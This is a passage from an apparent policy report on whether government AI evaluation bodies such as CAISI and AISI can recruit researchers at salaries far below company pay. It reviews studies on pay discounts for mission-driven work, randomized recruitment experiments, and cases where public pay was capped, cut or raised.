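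A few very high bids inflated that result. After adjustment for the bidders' experience and other characteristics, the difference was $49, and excluding extreme bids reduced it to about $30. The statement also promised excellent service to customers, which may have separately affected the bids. Most of the bidders gave up no pay, since the start-up hired only one person for each of its two jobs.

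*Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* (Rauter, 2025) describes an experiment that Emanuele Colonnelli, Thomas Rauter and three colleagues ran with job seekers in Brazil. Participants, who had an incentive to answer honestly, rated realistic but invented job advertisements, some of which mentioned good environmental, social and governance practices. The average job seeker valued those practices as much as an extra 10% of average wages, which was similar to the value of a meal allowance or a private pension plan. The practices attracted about 60% as much interest as working from home.

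Of the 18 job attractions the researchers compared, this one divided people most. It appealed most to job seekers who were white, had degrees or described themselves as politically liberal or moderate. A government's AI mission could be similarly divisive. An evaluation body that one political camp strongly supports may be able to hire from that camp at lower salaries but have to pay more to hire anyone else.

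### What people say they would accept

The largest estimates of how much pay people would give up for meaningful work come from hypothetical choices. In *Accepting Lower Salaries for Meaningful Work*, Hu and Hirsh (2017) asked 245 Americans to name one job they could do that would feel meaningful and one that would feel meaningless, then give the lowest salary they would realistically accept for each. The averages were $32,666 for the meaningful job and $52,498 for the meaningless one, and the typical participant would have accepted 32% less for the meaningful job.

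Hu and Hirsh treat 32% as an upper limit because they had people compare the most and least meaningful jobs they could think of. The two jobs could also differ in hours, stress or status. Hardly anyone deciding between CAISI and Anthropic would consider either job meaningless.

To isolate meaning from the rest of the job, Hu and Hirsh gave 303 other people a description of work as a lawyer, a primary school teacher or a delivery driver. A random half wrote about how the job could be meaningful before saying what salary they would want. For the lawyer's job, those who did the writing asked for $51,444, and those who didn't asked for $65,039. The writing made no difference for the other two jobs. People may already have thought of teaching as meaningful, which could explain the result for teachers but not for delivery drivers.

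Hu and Hirsh also analysed surveys of about 37,000 full-time employees in 2005 and 2015. People who found their work interesting and useful were more likely to say they would turn down a job that paid "quite a bit more". The surveys didn't specify how much more, so an employee might have had a 10% rise in mind rather than a fivefold one.

In other research, Ward found that most participants across a series of studies preferred higher pay to highly meaningful work (Gies College of Business, 2023). They expected the money to make their lives outside work happier and more meaningful. Ward suggested that guaranteed health care or a stronger safety net might free more people to choose meaningful jobs.

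The Swedish data don't support the idea that financial security makes people more willing to give up pay. The pay discount for working in a sustainable industry was largest among the poorest fifth of workers, at 9.3%, although this pattern disappeared when Krueger and colleagues followed the same people over time. Probably few people in the study were as rich as an early Anthropic employee, so the question remains open for the very wealthy.

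### Where new AI PhDs go

New graduates' first jobs show people's actual choices rather than their stated preferences. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all the growth went to academia. In 2024, 62.75% of new AI PhDs went to industry and 31.59% to academia. Government's share was below 5% every year from 2010 to 2024, according to the same report.

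The academic share suggests that quite a few people with AI skills will accept less than a company would pay. Universities offer freedom to choose research topics, which the biologists in Stern's study also seemed to value. But some new academics are in temporary posts on the way to industry, and others may never have had a company offer. Universities also compete with evaluation bodies for researchers who might accept lower pay for work with a purpose.

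Government's small share of AI graduates depends partly on how many posts governments advertise, so it doesn't show that graduates dislike public service. An evaluation body with a few dozen technical vacancies a year could fill them all without visibly changing these figures, if the right people applied.

### The measured discounts and the AI pay gap

The table applies the main estimates to a package worth $1 million a year, somewhat less than Anthropic's average cost per employee.

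| Study and group | What people gave up pay for | Discount | Pay left from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, IT specialists | A sustainable industry | 9.8% | $902,000 |
| Rauter, Brazilian job seekers | Environmental, social and governance practices | 10% | $900,000 |
| Burbano, Mechanical Turk workers | An employer that gives to charity | 12% | $880,000 |
| Stern, biologists | Permission to publish | 25% | $750,000 |
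| Krueger and colleagues, teachers | Teaching | 30% | $700,000 |
| Hu and Hirsh, American adults | A personally meaningful job | 32% | $680,000 |
| Burbano, Elance freelancers | A socially responsible start-up | 44% | $560,000 |

Someone who left such a package for CAISI's top salary of about $197,000 would give up 80% of her pay. Even if she accepted the 44% discount from the Elance experiment, she would still expect nearly three times CAISI's top salary. A typical AI researcher with the preferences measured in these studies would therefore turn down the government job.

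The percentage pay cuts that people accept in ordinary jobs may not carry over to million-dollar packages, because highly paid people can afford to give up a much larger share. Someone who took an 80% cut from a $52,000 salary would have about $10,000 left, which is hardly enough to live on, however much they loved the work. The same cut from $1 million leaves $200,000.

In Sweden, by contrast, the discount shrank as wages rose, from 16.3% at the 5th percentile of the wage distribution to 3.3% at the 95th. The discount would shrink this way if a mission were worth roughly the same amount of money to everyone. Hu and Hirsh found no relation between household income and the percentage of pay people would give up. None of these studies included enough people with million-dollar offers to show how the discount changes at that level of pay.

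Averages are also a poor guide to the few people an evaluation body needs. Sustainable industries in Sweden had about 32% of the jobs in the study, so they had to attract many people with only a mild preference for such work. In theory, the 8.4% discount is what the marginal recruit would give up in pay, and people with a stronger preference would give up more.

By a rough calculation, the 2% of people keenest on sustainable work would give up at least 37% of their pay for it. This assumes that preferences for such work average zero and follow a normal distribution. The person at the edge of the top 32% is then 0.47 standard deviations above the average, so if she would give up 8.4% of her pay, one standard deviation is worth about 18%. The edge of the top 2% is at 2.05 standard deviations, or about 37%. An employer with few posts could therefore pay far less than the market-wide discount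 suggests, though 37% is still well short of 80%.

Hu and Hirsh found that the percentage of pay people would give up had a standard deviation of 24 points, not far from the 30 points assumed in the example of 5,000 engineers who could each earn $500,000. The next table applies the measured spread to a pool of the same size, under three assumptions about the average. An average of 32% corresponds to company work being meaningless, 10% is close to the Swedish and Brazilian estimates, and zero means that the typical engineer likes both missions equally.

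| Average discount | Engineers who would give up 61% of pay | Engineers who would give up 80% of pay | Salary needed to fill 100 posts if outside pay is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 550 | 105 | $195,000 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | $413,000 |
| 0% | 25 | 2 | $513,000 |

A senior researcher who left METR's top salary for CAISI's would take a 61% pay cut. If the average discount is 10%, about 80 people in the pool would accept that cut, but only eight would give up 80% of a company package. At its current pay, CAISI could fill 100 posts against million-dollar offers only if engineers saw no purpose in the companies' work. That is hard to believe of people who joined Anthropic because of its stated mission.

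These numbers depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, and the studies have almost no data at its extremes. If eight engineers in 5,000 would accept an 80% cut, a survey of 245 people would probably include none of them, and a survey of 1,400 would include only about two. Some of the spread in Hu and Hirsh's survey must also come from careless or unrealistic answers, which would exaggerate the number of people willing to make huge sacrifices.

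## Recruitment experiments that varied pay or message

When a government raises the salary for a job and better people apply, the cause may be something else, such as a new minister's interest in the work or layoffs at companies. Researchers can rule out such explanations by randomly choosing which candidates see which offer. Apart from the offer, the groups then differ only by chance, even in traits that nobody measured.

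Unmeasured traits can matter a lot in public work. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups of health workers in Zambia, one of which made far more home visits. The measured characteristics that best predicted visits explained only 44% of the gap.

### Two salaries in Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government sought to hire 350 development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The agents would find out which public services a community lacked and work with existing programmes to provide them. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied the recruitment drive, which covered 106 towns and villages. The job paid 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500) in 65 of them, chosen at random, and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. Everyone in a town heard the same figure, so candidates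 had little chance to seek out the higher salary.

The higher salary attracted more capable people. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last jobs than candidates at the lower-paying sites, who had averaged about 3,480. They also scored half a point (0.19 standard deviations) higher on a 12-question reasoning test. The higher salary doubled the number of candidates per site who had previously earned more than 5,500 pesos.

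These candidates scored slightly higher on Perry's questionnaire for public service motivation, whereas they should have scored lower if low pay screens for dedication. The evidence on their past behaviour is more mixed. They were about as likely as other candidates to have volunteered in the past year, but about ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work. Candidates may also have exaggerated their motivation in order to get the job, and they had more reason to do so where it paid more. Dal Bó and colleagues looked for signs of this and concluded that it was not a serious problem.

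The results suggest that abler people in this population also tended to be more motivated, and that a low salary therefore put off people with more of both, like the outstanding engineer in the earlier example. The experiment did not follow the agents into their jobs, so it can't show whether the better candidates did better work.

### What an elasticity of 2 means

The elasticity of labour supply to an employer is the percentage increase in the number of people it can recruit, divided by the percentage increase in pay. The Mexican sites with the lower salary averaged 18.1 candidates, and 42.9% of the people selected for an offer accepted. If the government had offered every candidate a job, it would have hired about 7.8 people per site. The sites with the higher salary averaged about 22.9 candidates, and 58.0% of offers were accepted, so the government would have hired 13.3 people per site.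 That is 71% more recruits for 33% more pay, an elasticity of about 2.15.

The estimate is rough because the difference in the number of candidates could be due to chance, and without that difference the elasticity would be only 1.07. Dal Bó and colleagues cite estimates from studies without random assignment that range from 0.1 to 3.9. The elasticity was estimated at 1.4 for Norwegian teachers and close to zero for nurses at American veterans' hospitals.

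With an elasticity of 2, an employer that wants twice as many staff has to pay about 41% more. In the example of 5,000 engineers, the evaluation body could fill 100 posts at $192,000 and 200 posts at $237,000, which implies an elasticity of about 3.3. If engineers responded as the Mexican candidates did, the body would have to pay about $272,000 to fill 200 posts.

A low elasticity also makes each extra recruit expensive. Suppose CAISI had 100 evaluators on $197,000 and wanted one more. It would have to raise pay by 0.5%, or $985, to increase its staff by 1%. If everyone got the raise, the new evaluator would cost CAISI her salary plus about $98,500 for her colleagues. It would be cheaper to pay more only for the hardest posts to fill, if the existing staff would tolerate it.

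The Mexican government might have achieved some of the higher salary's effect by contacting candidates sooner. It took three to four weeks after the exam to contact the people it had selected, and it never reached about a third of them. The higher salary reduced that share by 13.5 percentage points but hardly changed the number who refused. Some of those who didn't respond may have taken another job in the meantime. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British consultancy, also found in its work on police recruitment that administrative hurdles cause many eligible candidates to drop out. An AI researcher whose company offer expires in two weeks has even more reason not to wait.

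Pay mattered most for jobs far from home. Among the people the Mexican government reached, about 80% accepted a job less than 100 km away at either salary. Beyond 200 km, acceptance fell to 25% at the lower salary but stayed near 80% at the higher one. The EU AI Office may need to pay more to attract people who would have to move to Brussels.

### Career or community service in Zambia

Ashraf and colleagues varied the promise of a career rather than the salary. In 2010 Zambia's health ministry was creating a civil service post for health workers in remote villages, where charities had often relied on volunteers. Recruitment posters emphasized the chance to rise to better-paid jobs such as nurse or clinical officer in half of the 48 districts, and serving the community in the other half. The salary was the same everywhere and did not appear on the posters.

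The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. On average these applicants were less prosocial (concerned with the welfare of others), though the difference could have been due to chance. Ashraf and colleagues measured prosociality by asking applicants whether they expected to stay in the community and how strongly they identified with its interests. The best-qualified applicants were equally prosocial whichever poster they had seen. The trade-off between talent and prosociality appeared only among weaker applicants, although the estimates for each rank are imprecise.

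Ashraf and colleagues explain this by the applicants' other options. Someone with excellent exam results has other opportunities, so she is unlikely to apply for village health work unless she cares about it. A weaker candidate may apply because it's the best job she can get, and the prospect of promotion attracts more people like her. The selection panels mostly chose from the top of the list, so the two groups they hired were equally prosocial, but the career group had better exam results. If the panels had chosen at random, the career group would have been less prosocial.

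All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same things about their promotion prospects, so Ashraf and colleagues could attribute later differences in performance to who had applied rather than to what the recruits hoped to gain by working hard. Some people who had come to serve their community may have been discouraged to learn about the promotion prospects, but they were no more likely to quit.

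Over 18 months, the workers who had seen the career posters made 29% more home visits and organized nearly twice as many community meetings. Births at health centres rose by 30% relative to the other districts. About 16% of young children in the career districts were underweight, compared with 21% elsewhere. That difference is only marginally significant, but clinics in the career districts also recorded more child health visits and polio vaccinations.

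By 2019, only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for the training needed for a higher post, even though a newly qualified nurse earned $530 a month and a new health worker $290. An AI evaluation body would probably see more people leave, because the best-paid jobs its staff could move to are at companies. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that attracting people who expect to move on is a greater disadvantage when an employer needs them to stay in their original posts.

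### Higher earnings put off volunteers in Uganda

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found that the prospect of higher earnings discouraged prosocial people from applying for a job in Uganda. BRAC, a large nongovernmental organization, was recruiting women to provide basic health services in their villages. The work was part-time and had no salary, but the women earned money by selling soap, salt and other goods at a small profit.

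Existing workers' earnings varied widely, so BRAC could truthfully advertise the job with different earnings figures. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, some women read that they could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), others that they could earn up to 30,000, and a third group that they would earn at least 7,000 (about $2). The job's terms were the same for all three groups.

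The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest, but it also changed who applied. An earlier version of the study, Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, reports that women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw the highest figure, while those who had volunteered were 36% less likely to. When Deserranno later invited the new workers to donate privately to a health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest.

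The women recruited with the highest figure were also about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some were probably disappointed to earn less than expected, which wouldn't happen if an employer paid the advertised salary. But the difference in quitting shrank by 40%, and was no longer statistically significant, once Deserranno accounted for how prosocial the workers were. More prosocial workers also performed better, and the women recruited with the lowest figure carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC responded by playing down earnings when recruiting and presenting the job more as voluntary work.

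The three experiments differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Federal government | Health ministry | BRAC, new to the villages |
| Difference between offers | 33% in salary | Emphasis on career or community | Monthly earnings of about $2, $9 or $59 |
| Source of pay | Salary | Salary | Profit from sales |
| Candidates per post | About 6 | About 5 interviewed | 2 to 3 |
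| Motivation under the more rewarding offer | Similar or slightly higher | Lower only among weaker applicants | Lower |

Deserranno argues that people use pay to judge a job they know little about. In a separate test, 40% of women who saw the lowest pay figure thought the job was mainly about making money, compared with 47% of those who saw the highest. She also argues that when people already know the job and employer, higher pay should attract more applicants without driving away the prosocial ones.

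Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the Mexican and Zambian posts were also new. The source of the pay probably mattered too. A woman who heard that BRAC's workers could earn $59 a month had good reason to think they spent much of their time selling soap. A higher government salary doesn't imply that the work is more commercial.

The size of the difference may also have mattered, since the highest Ugandan figure was nearly 30 times the lowest. Deserranno notes that the Ugandan women varied little in education and income, which may be why higher earnings attracted abler applicants in Mexico but not in Uganda. BRAC had only two or three applicants per vacancy, so it also had less chance than the Zambian panels to select people who were both able and prosocial.

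Higher pay at an AI evaluation body is unlikely to have the effect it had in Uganda. Applicants for a CAISI research post can read what the work involves, and most know what companies pay. A researcher with a million-dollar offer would not take even a $500,000 salary as a sign that CAISI's staff were there for the money. Pay could matter more as a signal at a new body with a vague purpose, or at one that earned its income by selling services to the companies it tested.

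Changing who applies does not always improve a public service. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues report "no good news" from their attempt to improve the recruitment of agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone (*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*). Financial incentives and community monitoring were more successful, with little sign that they displaced other motives.

### Messages in police recruitment

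A mission may matter to the people who join and still be a poor recruiting message. Elizabeth Linos, a researcher in public management, tested postcards that encouraged people in an American city to apply to the police. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, postcards that asked whether people were up for a challenge or looking for a long-term career tripled applications compared with sending no postcard, and quadrupled applications from people of colour. Postcards that appealed to public service did less to increase applications.

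One explanation is that people already know police work is a public service. Those drawn to service may have applied without a postcard, whereas the others learned something new about the job. The People Lab's *Evidence-Based Strategies for Hiring a Strong and Diverse Workforce* (2022) similarly warns that repeated appeals to public service in government recruitment keep attracting the same kinds of candidates.

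Engineers who follow AI safety closely probably know why AISI exists. Other engineers may not know that its staff work with unreleased models from several companies, which few company researchers can do. Emphasizing this could attract people who care more about interesting technical problems than about public service, and it would cost almost nothing. But *Nudging Diversity* (Linos, 2021) treats applying as only the first stage of recruitment, followed by passing the assessment, accepting the job, performing well and staying. A postcard can persuade someone to apply without making the salary more acceptable to them.

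### From village health workers to AI engineers

None of these experiments involved engineers, and most of the candidates had much worse alternatives than AI researchers do. In Mexico, even the lower salary was slightly more than the average candidate at those sites had earned in their last job, and only 14% of all candidates were employed when they applied. In Zambia, just over half of the people with the necessary schooling had no paid work. These governments offered some of the better jobs available locally, while CAISI asks senior researchers to give up most of their pay.

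A raise of the same percentage as Mexico's would take CAISI's top salary from $197,000 to about $263,000. The pay gap would fall from 61% to 48% for a researcher who could earn METR's top salary, but only from 80% to 74% for one with a $1 million package. The table gives two estimates of how many people in a pool of 5,000 would accept the new salary. Both start from the earlier assumption that the share of pay engineers would give up for the government's mission is normally distributed, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. One estimate then increases the number of recruits by 71%, as in Mexico, and the other uses the same normal distribution to calculate how many would accept the new salary.

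| Outside pay | Willing at $197,000 | Willing at $263,000, Mexican response | Willing at $263,000, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $503,000 | 80 | 137 | 290 |
| $1 million | 8 | 14 | 20 |

The rise would be enough to fill 100 posts by either estimate if the body were competing with METR's top salary, but would leave at least 80 of them empty if it were competing with million-dollar packages. An elasticity describes a proportional response, so even a high one adds few recruits when hardly anyone was willing to begin with.

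The reasoning behind the Zambian result may carry over to AI better than the Mexican elasticity. Ashraf and colleagues expect the most able applicants to be especially prosocial where private employers reward ability well. An outstanding researcher who applies to AISI despite a seven-figure offer has shown that something other than money attracts her. If AISI can recognize her ability, it has little reason to fear that raising salaries somewhat will fill its best posts with people who don't care about the work.

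However, their model also includes a level of ability above which even the most prosocial people do not apply, because they would have to give up too much. A government's best applicants could therefore be highly dedicated but include nobody from the top of the field. Higher pay raises that level. In rural Zambia, the prospect of becoming a nurse was enough to attract better-qualified people, but no civil service career offers an AI researcher anything comparable to company equity.

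An evaluation body could test some of this itself. Randomly varying salaries would be difficult because AI researchers talk to one another and government pay scales are usually public, but varying the message would be easier. A body could email 5,000 researchers, telling half about its public mission and half about its access to unreleased models. If 2% of the first group applied, that would be 50 people. If 150 people in the second group applied, the effect would be unmistakable. But a 26% increase, like the one in Mexico, would mean only 63 applicants, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

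## What happened when public pay was capped, cut or raised

Recruitment experiments show who applies for a job at a given salary, but they can't show what years of low pay do to a workforce. Economists have studied this using cases where governments capped, cut or raised the pay of nurses, teachers, city managers and financial regulators, usually to save money or settle a political dispute. Most of these jobs have a strong mission, yet the people in them still responded to pay, and in several cases the quality of the work changed too.

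### How public pay becomes compressed

CAISI advertises a top salary of $197,200, the 2026 rate for Level IV of the Executive Schedule, which is the pay scale for senior political appointees. It offers no more because federal law normally caps ordinary federal salaries at that rate. An evaluator who reaches the cap gets nothing extra for taking on harder work, however much a company would pay her.

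Politicians set these ceilings and have kept them low. In 2022 the highest salary on the Executive Schedule was $226,300, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024). In 1998 large private firms already paid more than that, on average, for most executive positions.

Uniform pay scales narrow the differences in pay among workers below the ceiling. About 60% of federal workers are on the General Schedule, the government's main pay scale, where salaries rise mostly with years of service. Managers can promote people or give them bonuses but have little power to pay their best performers much more than their worst.

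Annual raises are a third constraint. Under a 1990 law, raises on the General Schedule should follow private-sector wage growth. Lawmakers granted the full amount in only two of the seven years from 2016 to 2022, and the average raise fell 0.6 percentage points short, or about 4% over the period. The formula also uses wage data more than a year old, so federal pay falls behind whenever private wages accelerate. And because the formula tracks wages across the whole private sector, a wage boom confined to AI would barely affect federal raises.

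The Congressional Budget Office compared federal workers with private-sector workers of similar education, occupation and experience. The last column of the table adds the cost of benefits such as pensions and health insurance.

| Highest qualification | Federal wage per hour | Private wage per hour | Difference in wages | Difference in total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | $33.90 | $28.90 | +17% | +40% |
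| Bachelor's degree | $45.40 | $50.60 | −10% | +5% |
| Master's degree | $51.40 | $61.80 | −17% | −4% |
| Doctorate or professional degree | $62.30 | $87.40 | −29% | −22% |

Benefits make up for the lower wages of federal workers with bachelor's degrees, but not for those of workers with doctorates, whose benefits cost about the same as in the private sector. Federal workers with bachelor's degrees earned 5% more than similar private-sector workers between 2011 and 2015, so their relative wages have since fallen.

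The median federal worker with a bachelor's degree earns more than the median private-sector worker with one. The federal average is lower because private employers pay their top earners much more. Among managers, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of pay is 44% narrower in government. Working for the government may therefore mean a large pay cut for an exceptional graduate, though a typical one gives up little.

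These estimates can't show what a particular federal employee would earn elsewhere, because they don't account for ability or motivation. They also leave out stock options. They come from a survey that included only 1,155 federal workers, of whom perhaps 115 had doctorates or professional degrees.

In a 2002 study, Harvard economist George Borjas examined how pay compression had changed who works in government. Since about 1970, pay inequality had grown much faster in the private sector than in the public sector, and highly skilled workers had become more likely to work in the private sector. This is what one would expect if skilled workers choose the sector that pays more for skill, though other changes over those decades, such as governments' use of contractors, may also have contributed.

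### Nurses on a national pay scale

National regulation makes nurses' pay almost the same across England, so nurses in expensive areas, where other jobs pay well, give up the most. If low wages select for dedication, as Heyes argued about nursing, hospitals in those areas should have especially dedicated nurses.

In *Can pay regulation kill?*, Propper and Van Reenen (2010) followed English hospitals over several years and compared local outside wages with deaths among patients admitted as emergencies with heart attacks. These deaths are a useful measure because the patients need skilled care immediately and have little chance to choose a hospital.

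A 10% increase in the outside wage was associated with a 7% increase in the death rate. In a hospital where 200 of every 1,000 such patients died, that would mean 14 more deaths. If nurses in high-wage areas were more dedicated than average, their dedication didn't make up for whatever the hospitals lost.

Following the same hospitals over time rules out lasting differences between them, such as a teaching hospital's better equipment, but not local changes that affect both wages and deaths. For example, a growing town might have rising wages and more patients than its hospital can handle. The link between wages and deaths also doesn't show exactly what went wrong inside the hospitals. Some may have been short of nurses, while others may have filled their posts with less experienced or temporary ones.

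That distinction matters for AI evaluation bodies because one with every post filled can still lack the skills it needs. A hospital's death rate at least gives managers some warning of this. If AISI failed to find a dangerous ability in a model, its managers might not learn of the mistake until someone used that ability.

### Compressed pay for American teachers

American schools show that a job's average salary can rise while the job becomes much less attractive to the most able people. In *Why America's Top Female College Graduates Aren't Teaching*, Hoxby and Leigh (2005) studied women who graduated from college between 1961 and 1997. The share of new female teachers who came from highly selective colleges fell from 5% in 1963 to 1% in 2000, while the share from the least selective colleges rose from 16% to 36%.

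Hoxby and Leigh found that pay compression explained about 80% of the decline in teachers from highly selective colleges. They had expected to confirm that the decline came from law, medicine and business opening up to women, but women's improved pay relative to men in other occupations explained only 9% of it.

Average pay for new female teachers had risen by 8% after inflation. But in states where teachers from highly selective colleges had once earned 157% of the average, they later earned 98%. Teachers from the least selective colleges went from 73% of the average to 100%. Combined with the 8% rise, these figures imply that real pay fell by about a third for teachers from highly selective colleges and rose by nearly half for those from the least selective.

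To separate the two explanations, Hoxby and Leigh used differences between states. In the 1960s, some states passed laws that helped teachers' unions organize, while others did so much later or not at all. Collective bargaining narrowed the range of teachers' pay. Women's pay in other occupations also improved at different times in different states, so Hoxby and Leigh could estimate the effect of each change separately. A given change in relative pay had about the same effect whether it came from inside or outside teaching. The narrowing of teachers' pay had the larger total effect because teachers' relative pay had changed far more than women's relative pay elsewhere.

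The study's main weakness is its measure of aptitude. The surveys didn't record each woman's test scores, so Hoxby and Leigh used the average score at her college. The study would understate the decline in aptitude if the weaker students at selective colleges became more likely to teach, and overstate it if the stronger ones did. Graduates of selective colleges are also not necessarily better teachers. Unions may have changed more than pay, for example by giving more weight to seniority in other decisions, and some of those changes could have put off high-aptitude women.

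An AI evaluation body could make the same mistake by judging its pay by the average. Suppose it spent an extra $1 million a year on its 100 staff. A $10,000 raise for each would please everyone but hardly affect where its ten best researchers chose to work. The same money could give each of those ten an extra $100,000.

### Wisconsin frees its school districts

In 2011 Wisconsin passed Act 10, which stopped unions from negotiating salary schedules, the kind of pay scale that Hoxby and Leigh blamed for the decline. School districts could then decide how much to pay each teacher. Biasi (2023), in *Wisconsin's Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets*, reports that about half the districts adopted flexible pay and the rest kept paying by seniority and qualifications.

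Existing union agreements stayed in force until they expired, and the expiry dates depended on negotiating calendars fixed years before, so Biasi could compare districts that gained the freedom to set pay at different times. She measured teachers' effectiveness by how much their students' test scores improved.

Flexible-pay districts began paying higher salaries to their more effective teachers, even though Wisconsin's districts didn't calculate this measure of effectiveness. Principals could apparently recognize good teachers without it. An evaluation body may also be able to identify its best researchers without counting completed evaluations, although a research scientist's work is probably harder to judge.

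*The Labor Market for Teachers Under Different Pay Schemes* (Biasi, 2018) compares two neighbouring school districts, Appleton and Oshkosh. Before the law, a teacher with a master's degree and four years' experience earned about the same in both. Afterwards she could earn up to $68,000 in Appleton, which had adopted flexible pay, but no more than $43,000 in Oshkosh. Ten teachers moved from Oshkosh to Appleton in the following four years, compared with four in the four years before. All ten were more effective than the median teacher, and their pay rose by 16% on average. The five who moved the other way were all less effective than the median.

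Across the state, teachers who left flexible-pay districts were much less effective than those who left other districts. Teachers who stayed in flexible-pay districts also improved, perhaps because they worked harder. In the five years after the reform, student test scores in flexible-pay districts rose by 5% of a standard deviation relative to the others. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, which is a small gain per student but worthwhile across a school system.

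Part of this gain came from drawing good teachers away from other districts. Biasi simulated every district adopting flexible pay and found a much smaller improvement in the workforce, because teachers would have less reason to move. The total number of good teachers would increase only if higher pay kept some from leaving the profession or attracted new ones. Similarly, if one government agency were allowed to pay AI engineers more, it could hire them away from other agencies without increasing the total number in government.

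The comparison has other weaknesses. Districts chose their own pay systems, so those that chose flexibility may have had better managers. Act 10 also weakened unions and raised teachers' pension contributions everywhere, which could have affected the two types of district differently. Biasi found that results in both types had followed similar trends before the law, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

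Flexible pay also opened a small gap between men's and women's salaries. The gap was close to zero in schools with a female principal and larger in schools run by men. Biasi attributes much of it to women being less likely to negotiate and more likely to feel uncomfortable doing so. A public body that negotiated each engineer's salary could have the same problem.

The law hurt older teachers most because the old pay schedules had favoured them. Among those eligible to retire, the share who retired each year rose from 15% to 34%. They responded more strongly to salary cuts than to equivalent cuts in their future pensions. If AI researchers respond the same way, AISI's practice of holding total salaries steady while its pension contributions grow is a poor way to retain them. Young researchers, who are decades from retirement, may value a pension even less.

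### City managers after their pay became public

In 2010 California required its cities to report municipal salaries, which the state then posted online. *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (Mas 2014) examined the effect on city managers, who are typically a city's highest-paid employees. Cities that had already published their salaries served as a comparison group, since the new rule changed little for them.

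In the cities that had to disclose for the first time, top managers' compensation fell by about 7% relative to the comparison group, and their quit rate rose by 75%. If eight in 100 managers had been quitting each year, 14 in 100 would quit at the new rate.

Mas found larger cuts for managers who had higher salaries, but not for those whose pay was higher than measurable features of the city and the job would predict. Cities therefore seem to have cut high salaries because residents disliked them, whether or not the managers were overpaid. Government AI salaries face the same pressure, because a minister who approved $500,000 for a research scientist would have to defend it to voters who earn a tenth as much.

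The pay cut probably doesn't explain the whole increase in departures. A 75% rise in quits after a 7% cut would be a far stronger response to pay than the Mexican job candidates showed. Some managers may have left because of public hostility, or because they learned from the published figures which cities paid more. The quit rate also doesn't indicate whether the managers who left were better than their replacements.

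### Financial regulators leave the general scale

Financial regulators are the closest precedent for AI evaluation bodies, because their staff also examine companies that could hire them for much more money. Finance pays roughly twice as much as the government for similar work, counting salaries and bonuses, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation* (2014). The gap is wider at the top of the profession.

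The US banking regulators began to leave the General Schedule during the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s. Hundreds of savings institutions had failed, and the government needed experienced examiners whom banks also wanted to hire. In 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which let banking regulators set their own pay. The act also directed them to keep their pay comparable with one another's, which limited the kind of competition between public employers that Biasi later found in Wisconsin.

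The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets, stayed on the General Schedule. Its lawyers and accountants could get much higher pay on Wall Street, or a smaller raise at a banking regulator. Moving to a banking regulator meant giving up little or no mission, so under the joining condition even a modest pay difference could be decisive.

About a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2000 alone, the agency lost 15% of its attorneys, accountants and examiners, more than twice the rate in comparable federal jobs. The CLS Blue Sky Blog attributes the SEC's staffing problems mainly to inadequate pay.

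In the Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act, which became law in January 2002, Congress gave the SEC the same freedom to set pay as the banking regulators. The SEC could then match what those regulators paid, though the law did not aim to match Wall Street pay.

### Was it the raise or the slump?

The GAO found that the SEC's attrition rate had already fallen to 9% in 2001, before anyone received the new pay, so the timing doesn't support crediting the pay law with ending the crisis. Even if the law had later halved that rate, the fall of 4.5 percentage points would have been smaller than the earlier six-point fall.

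Meanwhile, private employers had cut back on hiring. Technology shares began to collapse in March 2000, and by the end of 2001 the Nasdaq had lost more than half its value. Fewer companies were listing their shares, so banks and law firms needed fewer people who knew securities law. An SEC attorney who would have left for a large raise in 1999 might have had no offer in 2001.

The slump may not explain all of the early improvement. Congress debated the pay law during 2001, and some people may have stayed because they expected a raise. The SEC was also still losing staff at almost twice the rate in comparable federal jobs. That suggests a problem particular to the SEC, which is consistent with banking regulators paying more for similar skills at the time.

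If the slump did keep staff in place, that is still evidence that pay and job opportunities matter. The SEC's mission was much the same in 2001 as in 2000, yet its attrition rate fell by two-fifths when outside jobs became harder to get. Many of those who had been leaving evidently valued the mission less than what other employers offered. A fall in outside pay narrows the pay gap just as a raise does, without costing the government anything.

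Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef, economists who studied pay in finance, argued in a December 2008 paper quoted by eFinancialCareers (2009) that regulators could not attract and keep highly skilled financial workers because private employers paid too much. They expected that after the 2008 crash, regulators would be able to hire skilled people cheaply in 2009, as they had in the 1930s.

A regulator that depends on such slumps will be weakest during booms, when companies take the most risks and people with the relevant skills are most expensive. AI evaluation bodies have so far existed only during a boom. A crash in AI companies' share prices could help them more than any pay reform, but they would have to get through the boom first.

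### When performance pay led regulators to leave

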